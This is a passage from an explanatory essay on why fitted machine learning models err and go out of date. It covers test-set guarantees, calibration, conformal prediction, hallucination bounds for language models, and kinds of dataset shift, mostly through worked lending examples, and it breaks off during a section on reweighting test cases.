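# Why machine learning systems fail in some cases, and how explanations help detect outdated and unreliable models

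## Learned models and the explanations made of them

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule for prediction from records of past cases, instead of a programmer writing it by hand. This rule is called a model. Banks use models to estimate who will repay a loan, hospitals to estimate which patients will deteriorate, and public agencies to decide which files to review further. Models make errors, and their error rate can rise when new cases stop resembling the old records. Many researchers and regulators hope that explanations of a model's outputs will help people notice when this happens. Whether they will depends on where the errors come from and what the explanations measure.

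### Fitting and testing

A lender might keep a file of old loans. For each loan, the file records what the lender knew on the day of the application, such as the applicant's debt ratio (monthly debt payments as a percentage of income) and the number of payments missed in the past year. These facts are the inputs, often called features. The file also records whether the applicant later repaid or defaulted, which is the outcome, or label. A model is a function f that takes the inputs x of one case and returns a prediction f(x) of its outcome y.

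Fitting begins with a family of candidate functions, such as all straight-line formulas in the two inputs. The modeller chooses a loss to rank them, which is a number that grows as a prediction gets further from the outcome. Squared error is a common choice. With default coded as 1 and repayment as 0, a candidate that puts an applicant's risk at 23% has a loss of (1 − 0.23)², or about 0.59, if she defaults and 0.23², or about 0.05, if she repays. The computer searches the family for the function with the lowest average loss over the file. The search can use any input that lowers this average, and it uses no information about why missed payments go together with default.

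A low loss on the past loans used to fit a model is poor evidence that the model is good, since a flexible enough function can memorise every one of them and still predict poorly for new applicants. The modeller therefore sets some loans aside before fitting, as a held-out test set, and measures the model only on those. Because they played no role in the fitting, the average loss on them, or the share of wrong decisions, is a fair estimate of performance on new cases.

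But the test score is a fair estimate only for new cases of the same sort. Statisticians treat the old loans as draws from a distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of inputs and outcomes, and the test score estimates the model's average loss over that distribution only. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) states that theory allows a forecast of a model's quality on unseen data, provided that the data come from the same distribution as the training and evaluation data.

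An invented example shows how much the proviso matters. Suppose that a model errs on 5% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed ones, and that 90% of the old applicants were salaried. The expected test error is 6.5%. With 1,000 held-out cases, random sampling can move the measured figure by about one and a half points either way. If the lender then advertises to the self-employed until they make up half of its applicants, the error rate rises to 12.5%, even though the model hasn't changed. The margin of error doesn't account for this rise, because it covers only the random variation in drawing 1,000 cases from the old mixture. The lender also won't learn of the change quickly because, as Mougan and colleagues note, new cases mostly arrive without outcomes, and a loan can take months or years to go bad.

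Suppose, then, that the straight-line fit came out like this:

predicted default risk (%) = 10 + 0.4 × (debt ratio − 30) + 5 × (missed payments − 1)

The model is invented and simple enough to check in one's head. Past applicants had an average debt ratio of 30 and an average of one missed payment, so an applicant who is average in both gets 10%. An applicant with a debt ratio of 50 and two missed payments gets 10 + 8 + 5 = 23%, and one with a ratio of 20 and no missed payments gets 10 − 4 − 5 = 1%. The linear formula makes the arithmetic easy to follow, but it can produce impossible probabilities, such as −7% for someone with no debts and no missed payments. A real lender would more likely use logistic regression, which adds up contributions on another scale (the log odds) and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 100%.

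### Kinds of explanation

This lending model needs no separate explanation. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself", and anyone who can multiply can see how this one produced the 23%. A short decision tree, which is a chain of if-then questions ending in a prediction, needs no separate explanation either. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper on financial regulation, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) use "interpretable" only for models whose workings a person can follow. If people can take in only about seven rules at once, as a theory of cognitive load cited in the paper holds, models stop being interpretable while they are still small.

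Most models in use are much bigger. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, found that gradient boosting accounted for 32% of all reported uses of AI, more than any other type of model. Gradient boosting adds together a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the trees before it. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) applies the technique to datasets including one with 2,185 inputs for predicting how long a hospital procedure will take, and nobody reads through a model that large.

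Readability is not quite the safe harbour it seems, either. Lundberg and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index, then bent the relationship away from a straight line by degrees. Even at a moderate bend, a linear model began to put weight on inputs that had no part in producing the outcome. A reader of its coefficients would know exactly how the model worked and would still come away with a false picture of the risk. (Lundberg and colleagues had a method for tree models to recommend, but the point does not depend on it.)

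When a model is too large to read, an analyst can compute an explanation of a single output afterwards. A feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for that output. For the applicant at 23%, it assigns +8 points to debt and +5 to missed payments. LIME, one of the best-known attribution methods, runs the model on slightly altered copies of the case and fits a small linear formula to the results. A counterfactual explanation looks for the smallest change in the inputs that would have reversed the decision. If the lender refuses everyone above 15%, this applicant would have got her loan with a debt ratio of 30. A language model can also write reasons for its own answer, but those reasons are another output of the model, not a calculation performed on it.

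A summary of the whole model covers many cases, usually by ranking the inputs. An analyst can shuffle one input's values among the cases and measure how much worse the predictions become, or average the absolute values of each input's attributions across all cases. The ranking may not hold for a particular person. If debt ratios typically lie 10 points from their average and missed payments one from theirs, debt typically moves a prediction by 4 points and missed payments by 5. Missed payments therefore rank higher, even though debt mattered more for the applicant at 23%. Averaging also hides effects that are large but rare. For this reason, Lundberg and colleagues plot the attributions for all cases together. In American health records, this revealed risk factors for death that had strong effects on few people. *From interpretability to inference* (2019) notes that linear models are an exception,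 since the same coefficients describe both a single case and the whole model.

### Who receives them

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews with roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations. Among those already using explanations, machine learning engineers were the most common recipients, and they used them chiefly to check a model before release. Subject experts, such as loan officers and content moderators, came next. The people whose applications or posts the model had scored seldom saw any explanations. One reason was that the explanations often disagreed with expert judgement, in part because a model had learned a correlation that was not causal, and organisations preferred to resolve such problems internally. Attributions were the most popular technique, and Shapley values were the most popular type of attribution.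 No interviewee reported deploying a summary of the whole model.

Bhatt and colleagues also report that data scientists without explanation tools hoped to use them to find out why a model did badly on certain inputs. Several worried about drift after release and wanted to be alerted to it. One organisation could already measure how far each input had drifted, but wanted to match this against the inputs that mattered most to the model. Practitioners as well as theorists therefore had the idea that explanations might expose an outdated model. The sample did not represent industry as a whole, since most of the organisations already using explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit where several of the researchers worked.

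Explanation methods have since become common, at least in British finance. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 81% of the firms that used AI used some explanation method; 72% reported using feature importance, a general ranking of inputs, and 64% reported using Shapley values. These figures don't measure whether firms act on the results. In the survey, 46% of firms also said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because they had bought it from someone else.

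Each recipient can do different things with an explanation. A developer of the lending model can use the formula, or a ranking of inputs, to check whether the model as a whole makes sense. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues group validators and regulators with developers. A loan officer sees one file at a time, with +8 and +5 beside the 23%, and has to decide whether to trust the figure. The refused applicant has no use for a table of contributions, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think a counterfactual sentence may suit lay people better.

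### The Shapley value

Attributions divide credit for a prediction among the model's inputs, usually by a rule from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how a team should split its earnings when each member's contribution depends on who else is there. For a model, the inputs are the team members and the prediction is the earnings.

The method starts from the average prediction, which uses no information about the applicant. It then reveals her inputs one at a time and attributes each change in the expected prediction to the input just revealed. Because the size of a change can depend on which inputs came earlier, the method repeats this for every possible order and averages the results.

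In symbols, let M be the number of inputs and v(S) the expected prediction when one knows only the inputs in the set S. For an order R, let S(R) be the inputs that come before input j. The Shapley value of j is

φⱼ = (1 / M!) × Σ ( v(S(R) ∪ {j}) − v(S(R)) ), summed over all M! orders R.

Many orders put the same inputs ahead of j, so one can collect them. This gives the version that most papers print, among them Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*:

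φⱼ = Σ ( |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ) × ( v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ), summed over all sets S that leave out j.

Here |S| is the number of inputs in S, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly those inputs precede j.

The averaging matters when inputs interact. Suppose a different model has an average prediction of 10%. For one applicant, the expected prediction is 18% given only her debt ratio, 15% given only her missed payments, and 29% given both. Debt adds 8 points if it comes first and 14 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 11. Missed payments add 5 points if they come first and 11 if they come second, so their Shapley value is 8. The two values sum to 19, the difference between 10 and 29, and each includes half of the 6 points that neither input produces alone.

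Aas and colleagues list four properties of Shapley's division, the first being that the shares add up exactly. An input that never changes the expected prediction gets zero. Two inputs that contribute equally in every combination get equal shares. If a model is a sum of smaller models, as in gradient boosting, its shares are the sums of theirs. Shapley's division is the only one with all four properties, and Lundberg and Lee built on this uniqueness when they proposed the method for models in general under the name SHAP. The uniqueness theorem takes v as given, so it does not justify the choice of v.

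Calculating Shapley values exactly takes a lot of computation because M inputs form 2^M sets, which is more than a billion for thirty inputs. Aas and colleagues put the practical limit for exact calculation at about ten inputs. Software reduces the computation by sampling some of the sets or by using the structure of the model. For example, Lundberg and colleagues found a fast, exact procedure for models made of decision trees.

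For a linear model none of this machinery is necessary. Write the model as f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_M x_M, and let μⱼ be the average of input j. Every input not yet revealed stands at its average. Revealing input j replaces βⱼμⱼ by βⱼxⱼ and leaves the other terms alone, so the prediction moves by the same amount in every order, and the average over orders is that amount:

φⱼ = βⱼ (xⱼ − μⱼ)

An input's share of a prediction is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. In the lending model, debt gets 0.4 × (50 − 30) = 8 and missed payments get 5 × (2 − 1) = 5. Aas and colleagues start from the average prediction, which is 10 here, and adding the shares gives the model's prediction, 10 + 8 + 5 = 23. Lundberg and Lee print the intercept β₀ as the starting point instead, which is right only if the products of each coefficient and its input's average sum to zero. The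 intercept here is −7, so starting from it gives −7 + 8 + 5 = 6.

Aas and colleagues prove the formula for statistically independent inputs, but debts and missed payments are unlikely to be independent. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) point out in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the formula also holds for correlated inputs if one fills in the unrevealed inputs without regard to the revealed ones, as the lending model does.

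The shares still depend on the reference. If the past borrowers used for comparison had an average debt ratio of 25, the same applicant with the same 23% would get +10 for debt instead of +8. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still records opposite recommendations on which reference to use and on whether the unrevealed inputs should follow the revealed ones.

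## Why a well-built model still makes mistakes

Some wrong predictions result from bad work, such as a bug or a file full of mislabelled loans. But even when the modeller is careful, the records are clean and new cases look just like the old ones, the model will still err at some rate, and no one can lower part of that rate. This matters to people who use explanations to look for faults in a model, because some wrong predictions come from models that have no fault to find.

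### Error that no rule can remove

The lending model gives a default risk of 15% to each of 1,000 applicants who all have an average debt ratio and two missed payments. If this is exactly right and 150 of them default, a lender that approves them all makes 150 mistakes, and one that refuses them all makes 850. The lender can't use the two recorded inputs to tell the 150 from the 850, because the inputs are the same for everyone. Choosing at random doesn't help either, because a lender that approves each applicant with probability q can expect 150q + 850(1 − q) mistakes, which is lowest when q = 1, meaning everyone is approved. So no rule that uses only these inputs can be expected to make mistakes on fewer than 15% of the group.

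When applicants with the same inputs have different outcomes, even the best possible rule makes some mistakes, which statisticians call irreducible error. If p(x) is the share of people with inputs x who default, the best rule predicts the likelier outcome for every x, and its error rate is the average of min(p(x), 1 − p(x)) over all applicants. A better algorithm or more training records with the same inputs can't lower this rate. Squared loss also has a minimum. For a group in which 15% default, the best single prediction is 0.15, and its average squared loss is 0.15 × 0.85, or about 0.13.

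The minimum number of mistakes depends on what the lender records. Suppose the application form also asked about recent job changes, and 200 of the 1,000 applicants had changed jobs. If 110 of those 200 defaulted, against 40 of the other 800, the lender could refuse the 200 and approve the rest, making 90 + 40 = 130 mistakes instead of 150. If the defaults had split 90 and 60, the lender would have had more precise estimates of risk (45% and 7.5%), but approving everyone would still have been the best choice, with 150 mistakes. Some causes of default, such as a future illness, can't be recorded on any application form.

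The best rule to use is sometimes one that makes more mistakes. Suppose 150 of 1,000 loan applicants would default, and each default costs the lender six times what it earns on a good loan. If a good loan earns one unit, approving everyone costs 900 units in defaults, while refusing everyone costs 850 in lost earnings. A sensible lender would therefore refuse everyone, even though this is wrong about 850 applicants and approving them all would be wrong about only 150.

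### Too little data, or too simple a formula

A fitted model usually does worse than the best possible rule:

error of the fitted model = irreducible error + approximation error + estimation error

Approximation error is the gap between the best possible rule and the best function in the family the modeller chose to search. Estimation error is the gap between that function and the one the computer picked using finite data.

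Suppose the file holds only 20 past applicants with average debt and two missed payments. If their true risk of default is 15%, we would expect three defaults, but one or five would not be surprising, and about 4% of such files would contain none. If there were none, a model flexible enough to treat every combination of inputs separately would estimate the risk as zero. With 2,000 such applicants, the observed default rate would seldom be more than about 1.5 percentage points from 15%.

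The straight-line formula is much steadier because it estimates just three numbers from the whole file, but it makes errors when the true relation isn't straight. At another lender, for example, the default rate might be 24% for customers with a debt ratio of 10 (perhaps because they have hardly any credit history), 6% at a ratio of 30, and 24% at a ratio of 50, with equal numbers of customers at each level. The best straight line through these points is flat at 18%. It overstates the risk in the middle by 12 points and understates it at both ends by 6, and a million more loans would only bring the fitted line closer to 18%.

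A richer family of functions lowers approximation error but tends to raise estimation error. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, describes this trade-off in terms of capacity, which is roughly how much the best-fitting function can change when the data change slightly. Moving one data point barely tilts a straight line, but it can greatly change the shape of a fifth-degree polynomial. For families of limited capacity, statistical learning theory bounds the gap between a model's performance on its training data and its performance on new cases.

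Much of deep learning falls outside these guarantees because it uses model families with no useful bound on their capacity. These networks often predict new cases well anyway, and Grote and colleagues consider reconciling theory and practice one of the field's deepest theoretical problems. For such models, good evidence about the error rate has to come from the held-out test set.

### What a test score promises

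Here the guarantee is simple enough to write out. Let e be the model's true error rate and ê its error rate on n held-out cases. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 implies that, for any margin ε,

P( |ê − e| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). With 10,000 test cases, the margin is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If a model errs on 650 of them, the interval for its true error rate runs from about 5.1% to 7.9%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The inequality gives a conservative margin because it has to hold for every possible error rate. For a rate near 6.5%, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of about half a percentage point.

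The formula doesn't depend on the model's inner workings, so it applies to a neural network as well as to a straight line. It requires that the test cases be independent draws from the same distribution as future cases, and that the modeller settle on the model before looking at them. Grote and colleagues allow a modeller to use a test set only once. Reusing it makes the scores less reliable. If she compares 100 finished models on the same 10,000 cases, the margin that covers all of them at once is 2.0 points, and the best model's score will tend to overstate its performance. If she then adjusts the models in response to their scores, even this wider margin no longer applies.

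The 95% confidence level describes the sampling procedure before any cases are drawn. A particular sample can still be misleading, and we can't tell by looking at it. The margin also applies only to the average error rate across all applicants. If only 100 of the 10,000 applicants are self-employed, the margin for their error rate is nearly 14 percentage points.

### Calibration and prediction sets

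A lender can learn more from a separate risk estimate for each applicant than from a single error rate, provided the estimates are calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid described calibration using weather forecasts. It should rain on about a fraction t of the days when the forecast gives a probability t of rain. Likewise, if a calibrated model gives a group of applicants a 15% risk of default, about 15% of them default. A lender that approves 1,000 people at 15% risk and 1,000 at 5% can therefore set money aside for about 200 defaults.

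A calibrated model can predict how many borrowers in a group will default, but not which ones. In a group of 1,000 borrowers with a predicted risk of 15%, the model gives the 150 future defaulters the same figure as the other 850 because its inputs don't separate them. The group may also contain differences in risk that someone else could see. If half are salaried people with a true risk of 5% and half are self-employed people with a true risk of 25%, 15% is still the right frequency for the group. Calibration alone is a weak requirement. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated.

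Conformal prediction, a method developed by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, guarantees a failure rate even if the model's probabilities are wrong. The lender sets aside 999 past loans that weren't used to fit the model. It gives each loan a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to what actually happened. For a failure rate of at most 5%, it takes the 950th smallest score. If that score is 0.80, the lender lists, for each new applicant, every outcome that would score 0.80 or less, which means every outcome the model gives a probability of at least 20%.

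The guarantee follows from counting. If the new case comes from the same distribution as the 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950. Ties can only raise this chance. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but more of its lists will contain both outcomes.

The applicant with a 23% chance of default gets a list containing both "repay" and "default", which is always correct but not very useful. Everyone with a 15% chance gets only "repay", which is wrong for 15% of them, three times the advertised error rate. The guarantee still holds because it averages over all applicants, including those with a 1% chance of default, for whom "repay" is almost always right. A lender can use the lists to decide which files a loan officer should read, since a list with both outcomes marks a case where the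 inputs don't clearly predict what the applicant will do. But two applicants with a 15% chance of default get the same list, even if one will default and the other will repay.

### In what sense the errors are random

Test scores, calibration and conformal prediction all treat mistakes as a matter of chance. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on designing systems with machine-learned parts, calls this "a dangerous path". It contrasts software with steel axles, which break largely independently of one another, so engineers can calculate how much safety a spare adds. If two independent parts each fail 1% of the time, both fail together 0.01% of the time. Software fails on particular inputs, and every copy fails on the same ones. Most learned models, once fitted, give the same output for the same input, so adding a second copy of a model with a 1% error rate leaves the rate at 1%. Using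 separately trained models also helps less than it seems to, because models that learn from the same data tend to rely on the same spurious correlations.

The chapter describes a hypothetical obstacle detector for driverless trains that is right 99.99% of the time but consistently fails to detect wheelchair users. For them, the risk of a miss is far higher than one in ten thousand. An attacker who finds an input that fools the detector can also use it repeatedly, however accurate the detector was in testing.

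Hoeffding's inequality still holds for a completely fixed model, because the chance in it comes from which case appears next. Similarly, a loose paving slab stays in one place, but one can still estimate what share of passers-by will trip on it. However, calculations that need the errors to be independent or evenly spread are not valid. It would therefore be wrong to multiply the error rates of two copies of the model, take a repeated answer as confirmation, or quote the average error rate to someone from a group that the model serves badly.

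The lending model also shows that the same output can be right in one case and wrong in another. Two applicants with identical records get the same 15% and are both approved, but only one repays. Nothing in their records could show which one would default. The missed wheelchair is a different kind of error because the right answer is visible in the image, yet the detector gets it wrong every time. An investigator could find a pattern in the inputs that lead to this error, and better training images might fix it.

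*Planning for Mistakes* also advises designers to assume that they cannot accurately predict even how often a model will fail in future. This is a sound rule for real deployments because hardly anyone can guarantee that future cases will resemble the test set, though it is too pessimistic when they do.

### Why language models produce false statements

Language models usually choose words at random, favouring the more probable ones, so the same question can produce a different mistake each time. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. The paper treats such plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations, as ordinary classification errors in another form.

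The central theorem concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. A peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The theorem divides a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts (V) and errors (E), and assumes that the training distribution p contains no errors. The model gives each text a probability p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to errors.

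Now consider the task of telling valid texts from errors, where half the examples come from p and the other half are errors chosen uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this task if one labels a text valid whenever p̂ is above 1/|E|, |E| being the number of errors. Call its misclassification rate err_IIV, for "is it valid". Then

err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and their total probability under p.

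The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. Each error above the threshold adds 1/(2|E|) to the misclassification rate and more than 1/|E| to err, which is at least twice as much. For valid texts below the threshold, twice their contribution to the misclassification rate equals the total probability under p of the region below the threshold. This region's probability under the model is the same to within δ. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's probability there, since none has a probability above 1/|E|, and the rest falls on errors.

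A single unknown birthday is a simple test of the formula. Of the 365 possible dates, one is valid and 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. It is wrong only about the valid date, but that date makes up half the examples, so err_IIV is 1/2. Since δ is 0, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

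The theorem holds for every model, but it is informative only when δ is small. Pretraining reduces δ because it minimises the average of −log p̂(x). δ is the slope of this loss with respect to scaling the probabilities above the threshold. If the slope isn't zero, a slight rescaling would lower the loss, so a well-trained model that is flexible enough to make this adjustment should end up with a small δ.

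### Rarely seen facts

Spelling has patterns that a model can learn, and birthdays have none. To study the latter, Kalai and colleagues define arbitrary facts: each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a list and independently of all other answers. The error rate then depends on the singleton rate, sr, which is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. With probability of at least 99%,

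err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays).

Facts that appear only once in the training data matter because they indicate how many facts the data has missed, even though a model could memorise the ones that appear. The share of observations seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new, an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of birthday mentions concern people who appear only once, about a fifth of further mentions would concern people who don't appear at all, and a calibrated model will make up dates for them.

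Kalai and colleagues summarize this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of them wrong. Their formula, however, includes correction terms that lower this minimum. With perfect calibration, it is about 7.7% for a million training examples and about 18% for 100 million. They also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is close to the singleton rate, the share of facts seen once, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum. Consistent with the theory, false statements rose roughly in a straight line with the singleton rate in the simulations of Miao and Kearns (2025), reported in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. When they deliberately upset a model's calibration by giving extra weight to 312 examples, about 6% of the training data, false statements fell by half in some cases.

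Rarity doesn't explain everything. Titles of books and articles recur on web pages, CVs and reference lists, yet language models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suspect approximation error here, and they illustrate it with an old type of model that predicts each word from the two words before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same words with "He", such a model has only "out of" to go on, so it cannot choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind" more than half the time. (If one counts only those two words as the input, the error is irreducible.)

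### Abstaining and its price

A model can avoid false statements by answering "I don't know", which counts as valid under the theorem. A model that always gives this answer has an error rate of zero. The bound still holds, because if the training texts always give the date, δ is 1 for such a model and the bound drops below zero. Kalai and colleagues offer a less extreme example, a database and a calculator that answer a fixed set of questions and abstain on all others. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, but says accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions cannot be answered.

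So an error-free model has to give up calibration in the sense of δ. Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that giving it up isn't enough. They use a framework that Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024 to study how much probability a model gives to statements outside its training data, which they call innovation. Suppose that at most K of the |U| unseen statements are true, and that nothing in the data indicates which. Each unseen statement then has at most a K/|U| chance of being true. If K is tiny compared with |U|, nearly every statement the model makes outside its training data will be false, whether or not it is calibrated. More data won't fix this as long as the model keeps making statements outside that data.

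The argument from innovation depends heavily on the words "no clue". *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites Kalai and Vempala's distinction between arbitrary facts, which one has to observe, and systematic facts, which follow from rules. A model that has learned to add can correctly answer a sum that nobody has written down. The argument is therefore convincing for arbitrary facts such as birthdays but has little bearing on sums.

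Other work from 2026 attributes some errors to limited memory, even when the training data are complete. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, compare a language model to a Bloom filter, a data structure that checks whether an item is on a list and saves space by wrongly accepting a few items that aren't. They prove that, for facts without a pattern, a model uses limited memory most efficiently by giving high confidence to some falsehoods, rather than by abstaining or forgetting. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) distinguishes facts that were in the training data from facts that the model has enough memory to recall. A random birthday takes about 8.5 bits to store, so a model that devotes less than 8.5 million bits to a million birthdays cannot recall them all. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) describes these accounts as complementary, which seems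 right, since a fact can be missing from the data or lost in storage.

A system that abstains more often leaves more questions unanswered. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) notes that a system which abstains on every input never hallucinates, and treats the real problem as how large a range of questions a system can guarantee to answer correctly. Developers also have a reason to discourage abstention. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine give no credit for "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses three points and a right one earns one, guessing improves the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

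An experiment in the *Nature* version measured this trade-off. The researchers asked four leading 2025 models 4,326 factual questions twice each, and counted an abstention whenever a model judged its own two answers inconsistent. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from 28% to 9%. Right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%, and a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would show only that ten-point drop.

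## How a model goes out of date

A fitted model computes a fixed function f, so its average loss would stay the same if new cases kept coming from the old distribution. When the model gets worse, either the cases have changed or the way they reach the model has, and the remedy depends on which one changed.

### Kinds of shift

Write P(X, Y) for the joint distribution of inputs X and outcome Y. It can be split in two ways:

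P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

P(X) is how often each set of inputs occurs, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each outcome for a case with those inputs. P(Y) is the overall rate of each outcome, and P(X|Y) is how often each set of inputs occurs among cases with the same outcome.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays the same. If the lender starts advertising to people with heavy debts, more applications arrive with a debt ratio of 50, but applicants with that ratio default as often as they did before. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that every new input must already have occurred in the old distribution, since old records are no guide to new kinds of applicants. The model predicts each type of applicant as well as before, but its average error can rise if more applicants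 are now of a type it predicts badly.

In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes. Suppose interest rates jump after the lender has fitted its model, and borrowers with variable-rate loans struggle to repay. The applications look the same as last year's, but among people the model rates at 15% risk, 25% now default.

In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients have flu in an ordinary week and 30% during an outbreak. In both weeks, 80% of patients with flu have a fever, as do 20% of the other patients. The share of patients with a fever rises from 26% to 38%. The chance that a feverish patient has flu rises from 0.08/0.26, or 31%, to 0.24/0.38, or 63%. Label shift therefore also changes P(Y|X), but one can calculate the new value from the new rate of flu.

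The kind of shift also depends on what the model takes as input. Suppose a group of applicants all have the same debts and missed payments, but half are salaried with a 5% risk of default and half are self-employed with a 25% risk. If the self-employed share grows to 80%, the group's average risk rises from 15% to 21%. This is covariate shift for a model that uses employment status. The lending model doesn't use it, so for that model the change is concept shift, even though no borrower has become riskier.

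### Faults in the data feed

A pipeline fault can look like a shift even when nothing outside the computer has changed. Suppose a software update stops the debt ratio from reaching the lending model, and the program fills in the average, 30, for everyone. The model now puts the risk for the applicant with a ratio of 50 and two missed payments at 15% instead of 23%, so a lender that refuses only people above 15% approves her. In the lender's records, P(X) has changed because every ratio is 30. P(Y|X) has changed too, because the people recorded at 30 now include many with heavy debts.

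Retraining on these records would produce a model that ignores debt, since an input that never varies can't help predict anything. It would not restore the missing information, so someone has to repair the feed. Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, make the same point about a defective sensor. They argue that retraining may be unavoidable when the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, but that it does not fix broken hardware.

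In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Samuel Finlayson and colleagues warn that even a routine update to a hospital's record system can change how a variable is defined and lead to wrong predictions. They advise hospitals to check how variables map onto the model's inputs before a new system goes live, and to monitor the statistics of inputs and outputs afterwards.

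### Why nobody notices

An outdated model still runs normally. The lending formula turns two numbers into a percentage whatever the interest rate is, and the program reports no error when the percentage is wrong. The lender would find the problem only by comparing predictions with outcomes, which come late. Solozobov (2026) calls this wait a blind period in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*. It lasts days or weeks for card fraud, until customers report charges they didn't make, and months to years for insurance claims. If loans typically take a year to go bad, a lender whose model fails in January will have approved another year's worth of loans before the defaults reveal the failure.

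Sometimes an earlier outcome can stand in for a late one. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* gives the example of a model that predicts whether patients will survive for 30 days. A hospital can check after five days how well the model predicts survival up to then, and treat a decline as a warning. This shortens the wait, but it misses any change that affects only later deaths.

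The lender never learns whether the applicants its system refused would have repaid. If applicants with a predicted risk of 23% became as safe as those at 10%, the lender would keep refusing them, and its records would never show the mistake. Retraining wouldn't help much, because the new records cover only the people the old model approved. To detect such a change, the lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and accept the extra defaults.

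Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, study this problem in hospitals, where clinicians respond to a warning by trying to prevent the event it predicts. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, and treatment prevents this in 20 of the 30. The records then show 10 correct warnings and 90 false alarms, so the model appears less accurate as staff prevent more of the events it predicts.

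### What new cases reveal without outcomes

A lender that can't wait for outcomes can still detect a change in P(X) if it has enough new applications. But it can't, in general, tell from them whether the model has become less accurate. Suppose the same 1,000 applications arrive in two possible futures, all with average debt and two missed payments. The model predicts a 15% chance of default for each applicant, and the lender approves them all. In one future 150 default, and in the other 450 do. Any calculation that uses only the old records, the new applications and the model gives the same result in both futures, so if it is used to estimate the error rate, it must be wrong in at least one. Explanations of the model's outputs have the same limitation if they use only this information.

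Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this. Even someone who knew the old joint distribution and the new P(X) exactly could work out an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy only if further assumptions left a single possibility for the new P(Y|X). But anyone who knows the new P(Y|X) also knows the best possible classifier, so estimating an old model's accuracy is in general as hard as finding the best new model. Therefore, no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

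A simulation by Solozobov fits the theory. He took a public dataset of about 590,000 card transactions, introduced artificial shifts, and hid the outcomes for 30 to 180 days. A combination of indicators that don't use outcomes detected every covariate shift and every mixed shift. When he changed the relation between transactions and fraud but left P(X) alone, the indicators detected nothing. He also notes that many changes in P(X) are harmless, so a monitor that reacts to all of them will raise false alarms. Such indicators are therefore a poor substitute for outcomes.

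### Assumptions that make an estimate possible

If the lender can assume covariate shift, it can reweight its old test cases. Each old case counts in proportion to how much more common its inputs have become:

new error = average over old cases of [ P_new(x) / P_old(x) ] × (1 if the model was wrong, 0 if it was right)

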